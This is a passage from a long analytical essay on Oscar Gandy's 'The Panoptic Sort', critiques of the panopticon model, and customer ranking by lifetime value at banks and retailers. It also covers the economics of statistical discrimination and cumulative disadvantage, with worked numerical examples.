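Gandy's research on corporations concentrated on American Express, Equifax and TRW, a defence contractor that also ran a large credit bureau. He also studied the Direct Marketing Association, which led the industry's resistance to privacy laws. *Corporate Perspectives on the Panoptic Sort*, the chapter on these organisations, also includes a survey of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. The survey covered their marketing techniques, their worries about regulation and their views on who should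 deal with the problem.

Few of the companies took part, so the survey can't show how common any practice was among large firms. Those with the most to hide may have been the least likely to reply. The companies that did answer were worried about a consumer backlash against their use of transaction-generated information. This admission is more believable than most of what companies might say about themselves in a survey, because they had nothing to gain by making it.

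Gandy also ran focus groups in 1992, asking people what they knew about the technologies companies could use to profile them, whether they considered the practices legitimate, and how they felt about organisations sharing information. Sullivan, in *Uncovering the data panopticon*, describes the participants as quite sophisticated. They accepted that collecting personal information could be justified and even beneficial, but one view was that nobody should use it to "restrict or limit one's pursuits, happiness, or joy of life". This objection to how companies use information is close to Gandy's own. Focus groups can show how people reason, but not how widely the country shares their views.

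Gandy relied on opinion polls for numbers. In a 1990 poll for Equifax, 46 percent of respondents were "very concerned" about threats to their privacy. His 1989 article had used a more detailed survey from 1983, in which the Harris organisation questioned nearly 1,300 households with telephones for the Southern New England Telephone Company.

| Answer in the 1983 Harris survey | Share of respondents |
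|---|---|
| Very concerned about threats to personal privacy | 48% |
| Somewhat concerned | 29% |
| People begin to surrender their privacy when they enter the credit system | 68% |
| Organisations keep personal information in files for purposes unknown to me | 67% |
| A master file on a person's past behaviour would invade privacy | 78% |
| Selling information about someone's credit standing would be a serious invasion | 77% |
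| I have never been the victim of an improper invasion of privacy | 80% |

The share who were very concerned hardly changed between the two polls, although commercial databases had grown a good deal in those seven years. Gandy saw an inconsistency in the last two answers. Credit bureaus sell information about people's credit standing, so most of the respondents had probably suffered what they called a serious invasion. But they may not have known what credit bureaus did, or may not have thought of it when they answered. That explanation fits his later argument better, because it means people can object strongly to a practice without noticing that it affects them.

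Both polls were about privacy. They show that many Americans felt uneasy about record-keeping, but not that they considered it discrimination.

### The verdict

Gandy ended by calling the panoptic sort "an antidemocratic system of control that cannot be transformed". He thought it could serve only the purpose it was designed for, which was to rationalise and control human life.

Gandy gives two reasons for calling the panoptic sort antidemocratic. The first is that it widens inequality with each round of decisions, moving society further from the democratic ideal. The second is that if organisations use profiles to choose what to tell each person, citizens no longer have the same information to argue about. He predicted that the public sphere would shrink to "a ghostly afterimage" that looked different to each person.

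His 1989 evidence on politics fell short of this prediction. Most local campaigns had found neighbourhood clusters too expensive, so fears that the method would win elections had not come true. It had proved more popular with companies that wanted to stir up voters over public policy. Later campaigns showed that the cost was a temporary obstacle.

The claim that the system cannot be transformed is harder to accept. Webber's work in Liverpool shows that officials can use a classification to direct help to people. Lenders can change a scorecard or move a cut-off, and Congress had already forbidden them to use certain facts. Gandy could reply that such changes leave the organisation in charge of the sorting, which is true, but they may still affect the people it sorts. His own proposals for data protection would be pointless if no change could make a difference.

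Gandy gave scholars a limited task. He compared society to a moving train and wrote that scholars should raise doubts among the passengers and ask the engineers whether the tracks could carry a train so long and so fast. The book's last long quotation is from Ellul, who foresaw a society that committed no atrocities, satisfied every desire and allowed its members the luxury of "useless revolt".

### From surveillance to discrimination, 1989 to 1995

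Gandy put discrimination first only after his 1989 article, which was mainly about the balance of power between individuals and large organisations. He thought this inequality mattered more than the familiar one between people with and without information technology. The telephone company AT&T paid part of the article's research costs.

Gandy's explanation was partly economic. Once an organisation has a network and a database, adding another fact costs very little and makes the stored ones more useful for prediction, so the organisation collects more than it needs. The individual gives up a little privacy each time, and finding out what happens to the information would take a great deal of effort. The organisation also usually requires the information as a condition of service. He wrote that resisting may therefore be irrational, even for someone who dislikes the result.

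Gandy did not expect much help from the law. When a newspaper published the video rentals of Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee, Congress responded with the Video Privacy Protection Act. An early version of the bill would have required video shops to get customers' consent before renting their names to direct marketers. The final version let shops do so unless the customer objected. They had to keep the titles secret, but could sell a list of people who regularly rented a certain kind of film, which is the information useful to marketers.

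Near the end of the article, Gandy raised the problem that would dominate his later work. Privacy laws covered only information about identifiable people, so a company could compile anonymous averages for a ZIP code and "redline" everyone who lived there as unfit for investment without breaking these laws. Gandy wrote that discrimination would "simply take on new forms". Even perfect privacy for each resident would not have prevented this, because the company was judging the area.

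Gandy put sorting in the title of his 1993 book, *The Panoptic Sort*. In 1995 he published an essay in the collection *Resisting the Virtual Life* titled "It's Discrimination, Stupid", after the Clinton campaign's slogan about the economy. The essay describes "categorical vulnerability", the position of people who belong to a group that someone else constructed, and who didn't choose to join it and don't know it exists.

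This idea undermined a hope in Gandy's 1989 article. He had believed that people were close to resisting, because the surveys showed so much awareness and concern. People did protest against Lotus MarketPlace two years later, but only because Lotus had announced the product and they could guess that it included them. A lender makes no such announcement when it places someone in a risky segment.

### Whether a prison is the right model

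Lyon knew Gandy's work when he published *The Electronic Eye* in 1994. He found the Panopticon illuminating but doubted that it could describe a whole society. Following Giddens, he noted that prisoners spend all their time in prison, whereas customers and schoolchildren go home. Direct-mail companies also have a different purpose from prisons, because they "wish to include rather than exclude" the people on their lists. They try to channel people's behavior, but people still make real choices within those channels, and most enjoy shopping.

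Lyon borrowed the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman's distinction between people whom the market seduces and people whom the authorities repress. The pleasures of consumption keep the majority obedient, while a poor minority who cannot take part as consumers live under much stricter rules. Lyon thought the Panopticon fitted only this minority, which he considered a residual group and did not expect to grow.

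Gandy has a good answer to the point about inclusion, which is that a company that sends an offer to some households has also decided not to send it to the rest. Lyon was thinking mainly of people who get the catalogue, while Gandy was thinking of those who don't. Real choice is not much use to someone who never hears of the offer. When credit bureaus prescreened their files for promising customers, the same search included some people and excluded others.

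But this answer doesn't resolve Lyon's doubts about scale. Gandy wrote that the sort "reaches into every aspect" of people's lives. If most people lose only an occasional discount while a small minority lose access to credit and housing, then Lyon's picture of a comfortable majority and an excluded remainder is more accurate. Deciding between the two views would require knowing how many people rank low and how much they lose as a result, which nobody had measured across the economy in the early 1990s.

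Other critics have pointed out that Bentham's prisoners had to know about the inspectors. The Society Pages argues that people censor themselves because they can see the watchtower and believe that it may hold a guard who can punish them, so surveillance they don't suspect isn't panoptic. Bauman went further and declared the panoptic model defunct, arguing that it had suited armies of workers and soldiers but no longer suited modern societies. Boyne (2000), who reviewed the dispute, preferred to keep the concept and adjust it.

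Workplaces provide the best evidence that computers can discipline people in Foucault's sense. Shoshana Zuboff, an American social scientist, studied a highly automated pulp mill whose computer recorded the whole operation every five seconds. After a small explosion one night, managers could check the record to see whether the equipment or an operator was at fault. Zuboff found that where workers could see the data on themselves, they met the managers' standards before anyone had to enforce them, which she called "anticipatory conformity."

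The workers in Zuboff's study knew what the managers could see and roughly what they wanted. A borrower who knows that late payments lower a credit score is in a similar position, and has a reason to pay on time. But Hazem Salem didn't know that Kroger considered him "non-loyal", so he could not have changed his shopping to please it. Kroger didn't need him to, because it could adjust his discounts without his cooperation.

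Gandy's shift from watching to sorting therefore answers most of this objection. A sort can affect people who have never heard of it, and secrecy probably makes the harm worse because they can't contest it. But he can't also claim that hidden sorting has Foucault's central effect, that people come to police themselves. The "control" in his definition has to mean control over what people can get, not over how they think.

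He seems to have wanted more than that. According to the publisher's description of the second edition, identifying and classifying people made it more efficient to apply what Foucault called "correct training" to each group. On this view, a company shapes behaviour by sending each group the message most likely to work on it, which could happen without anyone feeling watched. Finding out whether such messages work much better than ordinary advertising requires experiments, and the comparison with a prison does not help.

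### What Gandy changed in 2021

Oxford University Press published a second edition in June 2021 with a new foreword and afterword. In the afterword, Gandy discussed large online platforms and machine learning. He told the Annenberg School for Communication that the platforms had extended surveillance beyond anything he had imagined in 1993. He feared that people would be unable to understand or oversee systems that increasingly made decisions on their own, whereas a clerk could have explained how a scorecard reached its total. He proposed public control of algorithms and voluntary forms of identification.

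Gandy was sceptical that cleaning up the data would fix the problem. Ananny (2022), in *Reflections on The Panoptic Sort*, quotes his concern with biases "inherent in the societal processes that generate the data". Even accurate records would pass on these biases.

Gandy changed his mind most about the collection of data. The 1989 article was largely about how much organisations were gathering. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *Lokman Tsui (Ph.D. '10) Interviews Oscar Gandy on Personal Data Protection, Privacy*, which predates the second edition, he called the fight against gathering information "a lost cause" and said that society gains a great deal from learning how people behave. He wanted governments to penalise harmful uses of information much as they penalise pollution, with fines and in some cases criminal punishment. He also wanted to bring back something like the Office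 of Technology Assessment, which had once advised Congress, to find out which uses did harm.

Gandy had no smartphone, but he assumed that companies still knew a lot about him because he belonged to a well-documented family. His wife had a smartphone and was good at finding coupons and discounts with it.

In the same interview, Gandy moved somewhat away from his 1993 verdict. He blamed the way Americans had allowed capitalism to develop more than capitalism itself, which implies that they could have done otherwise. He also imagined "personal shoppers", computer systems that would search the market for a customer and warn of bad deals. Such a system would have to profile its user in detail, but Gandy could support it because the profiling would serve the user's interest rather than control, and the user would have given informed consent.

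Gandy noticed a related difficulty. He had long criticised companies for sending different messages to different groups, yet he admired an institute that used this kind of research to win support for policies against inequality. He admitted to Tsui that this left him "in something of a box". One solution is to object to segmentation only when it works against the people in the segments, which is reasonable but much milder than the book's conclusion.

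Tsui also reminded Gandy of his own remark that critics had failed to produce compelling examples of harm. Gandy said this was partly because praise for targeted marketing far outnumbered stories about harm. He also observed that independent researchers lacked access to corporate data. Both explanations are plausible, but they don't supply the missing evidence, which was still lacking more than twenty years after the book.

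### The 2022 forum

The *International Journal of Communication* published a forum on 6 March 2022 to mark the new edition. Annenberg Press' *International Journal of Communication Publishes a Forum on Gandy's The Panoptic Sort* (2022) lists six reviewers: Mike Ananny, John Cheney-Lippold, Kate Crawford, Lisa Nakamura, Joseph Turow and Diami Virgilio.

Reviewers were overwhelmingly favourable and usually called the book "prescient", but some had personal ties to Gandy. Gross (2022) disclosed in his introduction to *Forum on Gandy's The Panoptic Sort* that he had supervised Gandy's master's thesis and known him ever since. Turow was a colleague of many years. Gross also said that he had been sceptical while Gandy was doing the research and changed his mind only after the book appeared.

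Reviewing the book in *Sorting the Future*, Cheney-Lippold (2022) praised it for treating prediction as paid work, done by technicians whose managers expected a profit. He also argued that the models tend to be conservative because they learn from existing data and so can only confirm existing assumptions. Nakamura (2022), in *The Panoptic Sort (2nd ed.)*, valued the book's attention to race and to private companies at a time when many scholars expected the internet to make race matter less. Nakamura also credited Gandy with creating the field of surveillance studies. That credit is generous, since Rule had published relevant work twenty years earlier. Virgilio, another reviewer, thought that later terms such as "surveillance capitalism", Zuboff's name for an economy built on capturing data about human experience, described much of what Gandy had.

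Ananny described how his reading of the book had changed. He first came across it in the 1990s as a computer science student who wanted to know how to get people's data ethically and their consent efficiently. At the time, he thought Gandy was holding back invention. Twenty-five years later, he saw the book as a positive account of what a democratic society could be, in which people had to achieve privacy together.

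Gandy (2022), in *Oscar's Comments on These Generous Reviews*, thanked all the reviewers and mentioned only mild differences with them. He said that he and Turow belonged to "somewhat different ideological camps", and that he and Cheney-Lippold did not necessarily agree about how algorithms affect society.

Crawford's review was the least comforting. She pointed out that in 1993 the cost of storing and processing data limited how finely companies could classify people, and that those limits had since largely disappeared. Gandy had advised scholars to raise doubts and talk to the engineers, but nearly thirty years later the hard lesson, she wrote, was that "this will not be enough".

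## Ranking customers by expected profit, 1994 to 2008

In 1993 most supermarkets knew how many tins of soup they had sold, but not who had bought them. Over the next few years, loyalty cards let them link purchases to individual customers. The British chain Tesco launched its Clubcard nationally in 1995 and hired a small data firm, dunnhumby, to analyse the purchases. Kroger later formed a joint venture with dunnhumby that became 84.51°.

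Websites got their own version of the card in 1994, when the browser company Netscape introduced the cookie, a small file that lets a site recognise a returning visitor. Web servers also logged things that no till could, such as the words people searched for and the goods they put in a basket but didn't buy. In *All That Glitters is Not Gold* (2002), Gandy and Anthony Danna, a recent graduate of his department, describe how companies merged these logs with till records, call-centre notes and demographic data from outside suppliers. They cite a trade-press figure that over half of America's thousand largest companies planned to use data mining for marketing in 2001, up from under a quarter in 1999.

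Don Peppers and Martha Rogers, two marketing consultants, argued in 1993 that a company should try to win more of each good customer's spending instead of chasing new customers. Marketers who followed them relied on the Pareto principle, a rule of thumb that 20 percent of customers produce 80 percent of the profit. To find that 20 percent, a company had to put a value on each customer.

### Customer lifetime value

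Customer lifetime value is the discounted profit a firm expects from a customer over the whole relationship. *Customer Lifetime Value*, a chapter of an online marketing textbook, defines that profit as the margin on the customer's purchases minus the cost of serving and keeping them. The simplest version needs the yearly margin m, the retention rate r, which is the probability that the customer stays for another year, and the discount rate d, which makes later money worth less than money today. If the first payment comes now, the value is:

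m + m × r/(1+d) + m × (r/(1+d))² + …

Each term is the previous one multiplied by r/(1+d), because the customer has to stay another year and the company has to wait another year for the money. The endless series adds up to:

customer lifetime value = m(1+d)/(1+d−r)

This example compares two customers who spend the same amount, using a discount rate of 10 percent. The second costs $40 a year more to serve, perhaps because they call often, and is more likely to leave.

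| | First customer | Second customer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly margin | $100 | $60 |
| Retention rate | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Lifetime value | $550 | $132 |

Retention accounts for more of the gap than cost does. If the second customer were as cheap to serve as the first but no more likely to stay than they are now, they would be worth $220. If they were as likely to stay as the first but still cost $40 more to serve, they would be worth $330.

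Suppose the company could spend $10 a year on either customer, in the form of waived fees and quicker answers. The spending is profitable if it raises the first customer's chance of staying from 90 percent to more than 92 percent, or the second's from 60 percent to more than 68 percent. So the first customer is more likely to get the waived fee, the discount for staying and the short wait on the telephone, while the second pays the full fee, hears about fewer offers and waits longer.

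The company may gain by making the second customer's service worse. If longer queues and fewer staff saved it $20 a year, this customer's value would rise to $147 even if the retention rate fell to 50 percent. An analyst looking at the company's records would then see that half of such customers leave every year, and would have more evidence that they were not worth keeping.

The formula assumes that m and r never change. *Estimating Customer Lifetime Value (CLV)*, an appendix to Gupta and Lehmann's *Managing Customers as Investments*, acknowledges that studies disagree about whether margins grow the longer a customer stays. Shops also have trouble measuring r, because a shopper who goes elsewhere doesn't cancel anything. Small errors in r change the result a good deal. If the first customer's true retention rate is 0.85, they are worth $440. Danna and Gandy quote two data-mining specialists,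 Michael Berry and Gordon Linoff, who admitted that predictions were nearly always wrong "at the level of individual consumers" but thought the few correct ones paid for the rest.

### Tiered service at banks and call centres

Sanwa Bank graded its customers A, B or C, according to BusinessWeek's *Weblining* (2000), and employees saw the grade when they typed in a customer's name. If an A customer bounced a cheque, the bank waived its $20 fee without question. B customers could negotiate, and staff made little effort for C customers. At First Union, another American bank, a system called Einstein displayed a coloured square for each customer in 15 seconds. Green customers got more flexibility on credit card rates, while red customers got less and might pay more for basic services. First Union kept its formula secret but said it included minimum balances, account activity and branch visits.

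The magazine's figures for the benefits of grading customers came from the banks. Sanwa estimated that concentrating on A customers had raised its customer service productivity by 14 percent in a year. A First Union manager said the software had contributed to an 18 percent gain over two years. The article doesn't explain how either bank measured productivity, or what happened to the customers with low grades.

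Peppers and Rogers called the least profitable customers "Below-Zeros" and wrote about "firing" them. Danna and Gandy think the Royal Bank of Canada did this. The bank estimated its customers' lifetime value, then moved more than 60 percent of those who paid a separate fee for each service into flat-fee packages, whose holders tend to stay. Danna and Gandy infer from an article by Rogers, who was not a neutral source, that the bank gave the others a reason to leave. The facts they report don't establish this, since the bank may simply have kept those customers on separate fees.

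Their invented example of two bank customers explains the incentives better. Bob has a high lifetime value but might leave, so the bank offers him a cheaper loan and a current account that pays interest. Alice has a low value and probably won't leave, so the bank raises her fee for using a teller. It tells both customers how much it values their custom. Alice's loyalty raises her lifetime value in the formula, but it also lets the bank charge her more without losing her.

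Call centres could sort customers by making some wait longer than others. *Digitising Surveillance* (Graham and Wood, 2003) cites a trade magazine's account of a system that South West Water, an English utility, installed in the mid-1990s. When a caller gave a name and postcode, the operator saw past calls, bills and payments, and could treat someone who repeatedly failed to pay differently from someone who had missed one payment. In this account, employees used their judgement about debt rather than a ranking by profit. The company's household customers also could not have switched to another supplier.

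By 2000 a computer could recognise the caller's number and choose a place in the queue before anyone answered. Graham, in *Software-Sorted Geographies*, quotes a brochure from the equipment maker Avaya that describes a call from one of a company's best customers. The system moves the caller up the queue, and the employee who answers hears a whispered "Top 5", meaning the top 5 percent. The brochure shows that Avaya was selling such a system, but not whether many companies used it. Graham and Wood state that call centres were answering profitable callers first, but cite no study that measured this.

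If companies did move more profitable callers up the queue, other callers waited longer as a result. Suppose four people are waiting and each call takes five minutes. Moving the last caller to the front saves that caller 15 minutes and makes each of the other three wait five minutes longer.

### Angels and demons at Best Buy

The electronics chain Best Buy provides the best evidence that a company meant to discourage some of its customers, because its chief executive, Brad Anderson, said so publicly. He compared certain shoppers to "somebody going to an ATM and getting money out without putting any in" (Freed 2004, *The customer is always right?*, Associated Press). Freed's examples included people who bought only during big sales and people who claimed a rebate and then returned the product.

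That November Anderson told the Wall Street Journal that he wanted to separate the "angels" among Best Buy's 1.5 million daily customers from the "devils" (McWilliams, 2004, *Analyzing Customers, Best Buy Decides Not All Are Welcome*). Angels bought high-definition televisions and newly released DVDs without waiting for the price to drop. Devils returned goods and bought them back at the discount for returned merchandise, or resold heavily discounted items on eBay. Anderson said they could "wreak enormous economic havoc". Best Buy took some shoppers it considered undesirable off its mailing lists and tightened its returns policy. HeraldNet's *Best-laid plans* reported that the company also planned to refit its stores around five types of customer, including "Barry", an affluent professional, and "Jill", a suburban mother.

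The idea came from Larry Selden, a professor at Columbia Business School, whose book called the two groups angel and demon customers. The school's summary of the case, *Best Buy's Brilliant Bouncer*, reports that the first stores to adopt the plan had higher sales and profits, and that a larger share of their visitors bought something. These results come from Selden's own employer, and they don't show how much of the gain came from deterring demon customers and how much from refitting the stores to please the best ones.

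Anderson's comparison is fair to someone who collects a rebate and returns the product, but unfair to a shopper who buys a cheap item at the advertised price, since Best Buy set that price to bring people in. Most of Best Buy's devils had at least done the things that cost it money, whereas Alice's bank raises her fee because she fits a profile, which makes her case statistical discrimination.

### Weblining

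Marcia Stepanek, who wrote the BusinessWeek article, called these practices "weblining", after redlining. She used the word for higher fees and worse service as well as for offers that some people never see. Danna and Gandy distinguish between charging a customer more, which they call "an invitation to leave quietly", and withholding an offer altogether. Amazon's customers discovered its price test in 2000 by comparing what they had paid, but people who never receive an offer have no price to compare.

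One of the cases had a clear racial pattern. Kozmo, a company that delivered films and snacks ordered online, had distribution centres in mostly Black neighbourhoods of Washington and New York but would not deliver to their residents. Its executives said they had chosen delivery areas by how many residents used the internet. Danna and Gandy report that MSNBC reporters found a similar pattern in the other cities where Kozmo operated. This was closer to redlining than to ranking by lifetime value, because Kozmo judged areas rather than individual customers.

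Companies could have ranked people by race. A 1999 catalogue from Acxiom, a firm that sold data on 95 million American households, offered to label people by ethnicity and religion, with B for Black and J for Jewish. BusinessWeek doesn't name a bank that used these labels to decide how to treat customers, and First Union did not include them among the factors it disclosed. Balances and account activity can still act as proxies for race, since Black and white families have unequal wealth, but nobody published a test of whether the banks' grades differed by race.

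Danna and Gandy suggest that a business practice is ethical only if it can survive publicity, and some loyalty programmes did not. In 1999 two American food chains, Nob Hill Foods and Wild Oats Markets, stopped giving discounts to cardholders after customers complained that the practice seemed discriminatory. A Wild Oats spokesman said people mostly resented "the snob factor". They were objecting to a visible difference between people with a card and people without one. A bank's secret grades distinguished between customers more than the cards did, but few customers knew enough about the grades to complain.

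### Social sorting and the surveillant assemblage

The records that made these rankings possible came from shops, banks, websites and data suppliers that had built their systems separately. In *The surveillant assemblage*, Haggerty and Ericson (2000) argued that neither Bentham's panopticon, a prison with a single inspection lodge, nor Orwell's Big Brother accounted for this convergence. They took the word "assemblage" from the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, and used it for a loose combination of systems that nobody had designed as a whole. In their account, these systems break a person's life into streams of data, such as purchases, journeys and medical records, and organisations recombine the streams into a "data double". The double can then affect what services the person gets, often without their knowledge. *Data Double*, a summary of the article, adds that institutions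 rank pieces of information by how useful each is for discriminating between people.

In 1999, the online advertising company DoubleClick tried to build such doubles when it bought Abacus, which kept records of offline purchases. Its plan to combine those purchase records with people's browsing data caused an outcry and a long court case. The merger fits the assemblage better than the panopticon, but we need Gandy's idea of assessment to explain why DoubleClick wanted the records.

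Haggerty and Ericson also thought that surveillance was becoming less hierarchical, because it now reached groups who had once escaped it. They were probably right about who was watched, but the consequences of being watched were still hierarchical. A bank may well keep more data on its best customer than on anyone else, and it waives that customer's fees because of what it has recorded.

Lyon paid more attention to these consequences in *Surveillance as Social Sorting* (2003). Social sorting is his term for surveillance that places people in categories so that they can be treated differently. He applied it to police in Toronto, who had started using laptops in their cars to search records and predict where an offender might strike next, and to marketers, who used purchases and postcodes to decide who deserved attention. He wrote that valuable groups got special deals and efficient after-sales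 service, while everyone else got less information and worse service. In 1994 he had stressed that direct marketers wanted to include people. By 2003 his view was much closer to Gandy's, although he insisted that sorting was "not a conspiracy of evil intentions" and could also do good.

Lyon, like Gandy, was concerned with whole groups, and Graham and Wood also found privacy an inadequate answer to growing inequality. But the term "social sorting" is too broad to distinguish harmful categories from useful ones by itself, since it also covers a hospital sorting patients by urgency.

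These writers had little evidence of their own about what happened to low-ranked customers. Lyon cited Stepanek's article for weblining, and so did Danna and Gandy, so their accounts don't independently confirm it. Graham sometimes read too much into company documents. He quoted Cisco, which makes internet equipment, on slowing down a "scavenger class" during congestion, and took the term to mean marginalised users. Cisco's text refers to applications that contribute little to an organisation's objectives, which could include an executive's music downloads.

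Turow, Gandy's colleague, concentrated on how customers would react. In his 2006 book *Niche Envy* he argued that marketers were teaching people to expect unequal treatment. Customers would not know how a company ranked them or what it offered their neighbours, so they would come to suspect, with envy, that someone else was getting a better deal. In a 2005 survey by Turow and his colleagues, 64 percent of American adults who used the internet did not know that an online shop could legally charge people different prices at the same time of day. This ignorance helps explain why so few customers protested, but it suggests that the suspicion Turow predicted was not yet widespread.

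### Do good customers subsidise bad ones?

Marketers replied that equal service is unfair too, because profitable customers pay for costly ones. An Acxiom executive compared ranking to the frequent-flier programmes that airlines had run for years. A manager at SAS, a software company, told BusinessWeek that a busy website would collapse if it offered "the good stuff" to everyone.

The argument works for customers who cost a company more than they bring in. If a shopper's returns and rebates lose Best Buy $30 a year, the money has to come from other customers or from shareholders. Danna and Gandy's own definition of price discrimination, taken from the economist George Stigler, gives the marketers some support. Stigler defined it as selling similar goods at prices that are different multiples of marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more. By that definition, a bank that charges everyone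 the same fee discriminates in favour of the customers who are most expensive to serve.

But the customer worth $132 isn't being subsidised. They bring in $60 a year after the extra $40 it costs to serve them, and if they left, the company would have $60 less a year to put towards rent and other fixed costs. The Pareto principle doesn't prove a subsidy either. If 20 percent of customers produce 80 percent of the profit, the other 80 percent together still produce the remaining 20 percent, even if some of them lose the company money.

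A company that only wanted to end subsidies could charge for whatever causes the cost, without ranking anyone. Alice's bank could charge everyone who uses a teller, and Best Buy could apply a stricter returns policy to every shopper. Bob gets his cheaper loan because he might leave, and the bank would have the same reason to offer it even if he cost more to serve than Alice.

The argument also implies that good customers get their money back. Competition could bring this about, as it does for Bob, but the companies' own figures, which cover staff productivity, sales and profits, don't measure it. The timber company Weyerhaeuser used ranking software to help drop about half the distributors who bought from its door factory in Wisconsin, and orders doubled to more than 800,000 doors a year. BusinessWeek does not report whether the remaining distributors paid less. Testing the claim would require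 the margin on each customer and the prices each paid, before and after ranking began.

Some subsidies are also deliberate. Graham points out that public services once used them to give everyone access on similar terms, although he warns against idealising a system that was often very unequal. Whether costly customers ought to pay more depends partly on why they cost more, which the formula leaves out. A pensioner who needs a teller because she can't read the screen of a cash machine may have the same m as a man who resells discounted televisions on eBay.

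## Rational discrimination and cumulative disadvantage, 2009 to 2011

A bank that sees only the margin on each account can't tell that pensioner from that reseller, so it treats them alike. The American economists Edmund Phelps, in 1972, and Kenneth Arrow, in 1973, explained why a firm with no prejudice might similarly use race or sex to judge people it knows little about, treating them as typical members of their group.

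Gandy thought this explanation had become an excuse, and he used the term "rational discrimination" for statistical discrimination that people defend because it serves the decision-maker's interests. In *Coming to Terms with Chance* (2009), he argued that the growing use of statistics in decisions about people's lives widens the gaps between groups, because bad luck early in life makes later hardship more likely. He continued the argument in a 2010 article, "Engaging Rational Discrimination", and in his 2011 essay on consumer protection.

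### Predicting a person from a group

An employer who can't cheaply find out how good each applicant is may use race or sex as a stand-in. Phelps compared this employer to a traveller in a strange town who always eats outside the hotel. The hotel would sometimes have served a better meal, but the traveller avoids the trouble of investigating and usually eats better.

Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, set out the model in a simple form. The firm sees a signal, such as a test result or a credit score, which equals the person's true value plus a random error. It also knows the average for the person's group. Its best prediction is:

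predicted value = (1 − γ) × group mean + γ × own signal

Here γ is the signal's reliability, the share of the variation in signals that comes from real differences between people rather than error. If γ is 1, the signal is perfect and the group doesn't affect the prediction, while at 0 the signal is worthless and everyone in the group gets the same prediction.

Suppose two people each have a signal of 700, their groups average 600 and 650, and γ is 0.5. The firm predicts 650 for the first person and 675 for the second. With a cut-off of 660, it refuses the first and accepts the second. A member of the first group needs a signal of 720 to be accepted, while a member of the second needs only 670.

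The firm hasn't made a mistake. Some people reach 700 partly by luck, and luck accounts for more of the 700s in a group with a lower average. If the firm accepted everyone who reached 700, those from the lower-average group would turn out worse on average.

Groups with the same average can also fare differently if the firm knows less about one of them. The firm will accept fewer people from that group if it is selective, but more if it accepts almost everyone. Suppose both groups average 600, but γ is 0.8 for the first and 0.4 for the second, whose members may have shorter credit histories. A signal of 700 then leads to a prediction of 680 for someone in the first group and 640 for someone in the second. If true values in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50, a cut-off of 660 admits about 9 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the second. Lowering the cut-off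 to 560 admits about 81 percent of the first group and 90 percent of the second.

Aigner and Cain denied that Phelps had described economic discrimination, because in his model each worker's pay matches the best available estimate of their productivity, and two groups of equal ability earn the same on average. They also disliked the usual definition of statistical discrimination, which contrasts a group's average with a person's own characteristics, because a test score can itself be seen as membership of the group of people who got that score. This is a good objection, and it applies to every item on a lender's scorecard.

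But equal average treatment depends on the firm being indifferent to risk. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, describe Aigner and Cain's own extension, in which employers dislike risk. The group with noisier signals then earns less on average, even if its members are just as able.

Aigner and Cain also doubted that employers could underrate a group for long, since competitors who judged its members correctly would profit by hiring them. Later economists have taken the possibility of lasting mistakes more seriously, and *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) surveys their models. Arrow had raised a different problem, that employers might be right about a group only because of how they treat it.

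### Beliefs that make themselves true

In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) developed Arrow's idea with a model of two groups of workers who start out identical.

Workers can train for a skilled job that is worth $1,000 to them. Training costs some of them almost nothing and others as much as $1,000, with costs spread evenly in between. Employers can't see who has trained, but they have a test. It passes 40 percent of trained workers, fails 80 percent of untrained ones, and gives everyone else an unclear result. An employer gains $1,000 by hiring a trained worker and loses $3,000 by hiring an untrained one. Employers therefore hire everyone who passes and nobody who fails, and have to decide whether to hire workers with unclear results.

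| Per 100 workers | Employers accept unclear results | Employers reject unclear results |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the job with training | 100% | 40% |
| Chance of the job without training | 20% | 0% |
| Value of training to a worker | $800 | $400 |
| Workers who train | 80 | 40 |
| Trained workers with unclear results | 48 | 24 |
| Untrained workers with unclear results | 4 | 12 |
| Employers' profit from hiring all those with unclear results | $36,000 | −$12,000 |

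Either policy makes sense once employers have adopted it. If they accept unclear results from one group and reject them from the other, 80 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second will train. Employers will be right that the second group is less qualified, and an outsider might conclude that its members are lazy or less able. Coate and Loury write that group identity is informative here "only because employers expect it to" be.

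This also explains why competition may not solve the problem. Workers decide whether to train before they know which employer they will meet, so one lenient employer hardly changes their decision and loses money on the people it hires. Employers would have to change together, or the government would have to make them.

One remedy is to require employers to hire from both groups at the same rate. In the example, employers take 84 percent of the favoured group. If this group makes up 90 percent of workers, employers will want to keep that rate and raise the other group's to match. The policy might persuade the second group that training is worthwhile, and then both groups end up in the first column. But employers who still doubt the second group can reach 84 percent only by hiring many people who fail the test. In the worst outcome, an untrained member of this group gets the job 80 percent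 of the time. Training is then worth only $200, and 20 percent of the group train, half as many as before the policy. Coate and Loury proved that affirmative action can succeed or fail in these ways, depending on the test, the costs and the pay.

Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2021) ran laboratory experiments on a related policy, which subsidized firms for hiring workers from the group they had been avoiding. The subsidies almost eliminated discriminatory hiring, but discrimination returned to its earlier level after most of them ended. Longer subsidies had somewhat more lasting effects, partly because participants were slow to change their beliefs.

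In the lecture *Race and Cumulative Disadvantage*, given two years before the book, Gandy (2007) used a simpler example of Loury's. Taxi drivers who believe that Black men are more likely to rob them drive past many Black men, and those who have another way to travel stop hailing taxis. If 2 of every 100 Black men hailing taxis meant to rob the driver, and 80 of the honest ones give up, the share of robbers among those still hailing rises from 2 percent to 10 percent, although nobody has become more dishonest.

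A consumer lender could have the same effect. People who expect a refusal have less reason to apply or to build good credit, so the lender's remaining applicants may look worse. Fang and Moro note that the theory applies to markets other than employment, and that most of these models don't explain which group ends up worse off, implicitly leaving that to history. Gandy's work was largely about that history.

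### How small gaps grow

Gandy took the idea of cumulative disadvantage from a US National Research Council panel that had studied how to measure racial discrimination. The panel objected that researchers usually looked for discrimination in one decision at one time, so they could miss the effects of earlier decisions, including those made in other areas of life or about a person's parents.

Suppose people have to pass five gates in a row, such as a good school, a first job, a flat, a bank loan and a mortgage. If 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of another pass each gate, then 59 percent of the first group and 33 percent of the second pass all five. The gap at any single gate is 10 percentage points, but the final gap is 26. Each gate would satisfy the American rule of thumb for hiring tests, under which a group's pass rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's, but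 the five gates together would fall well short of it.

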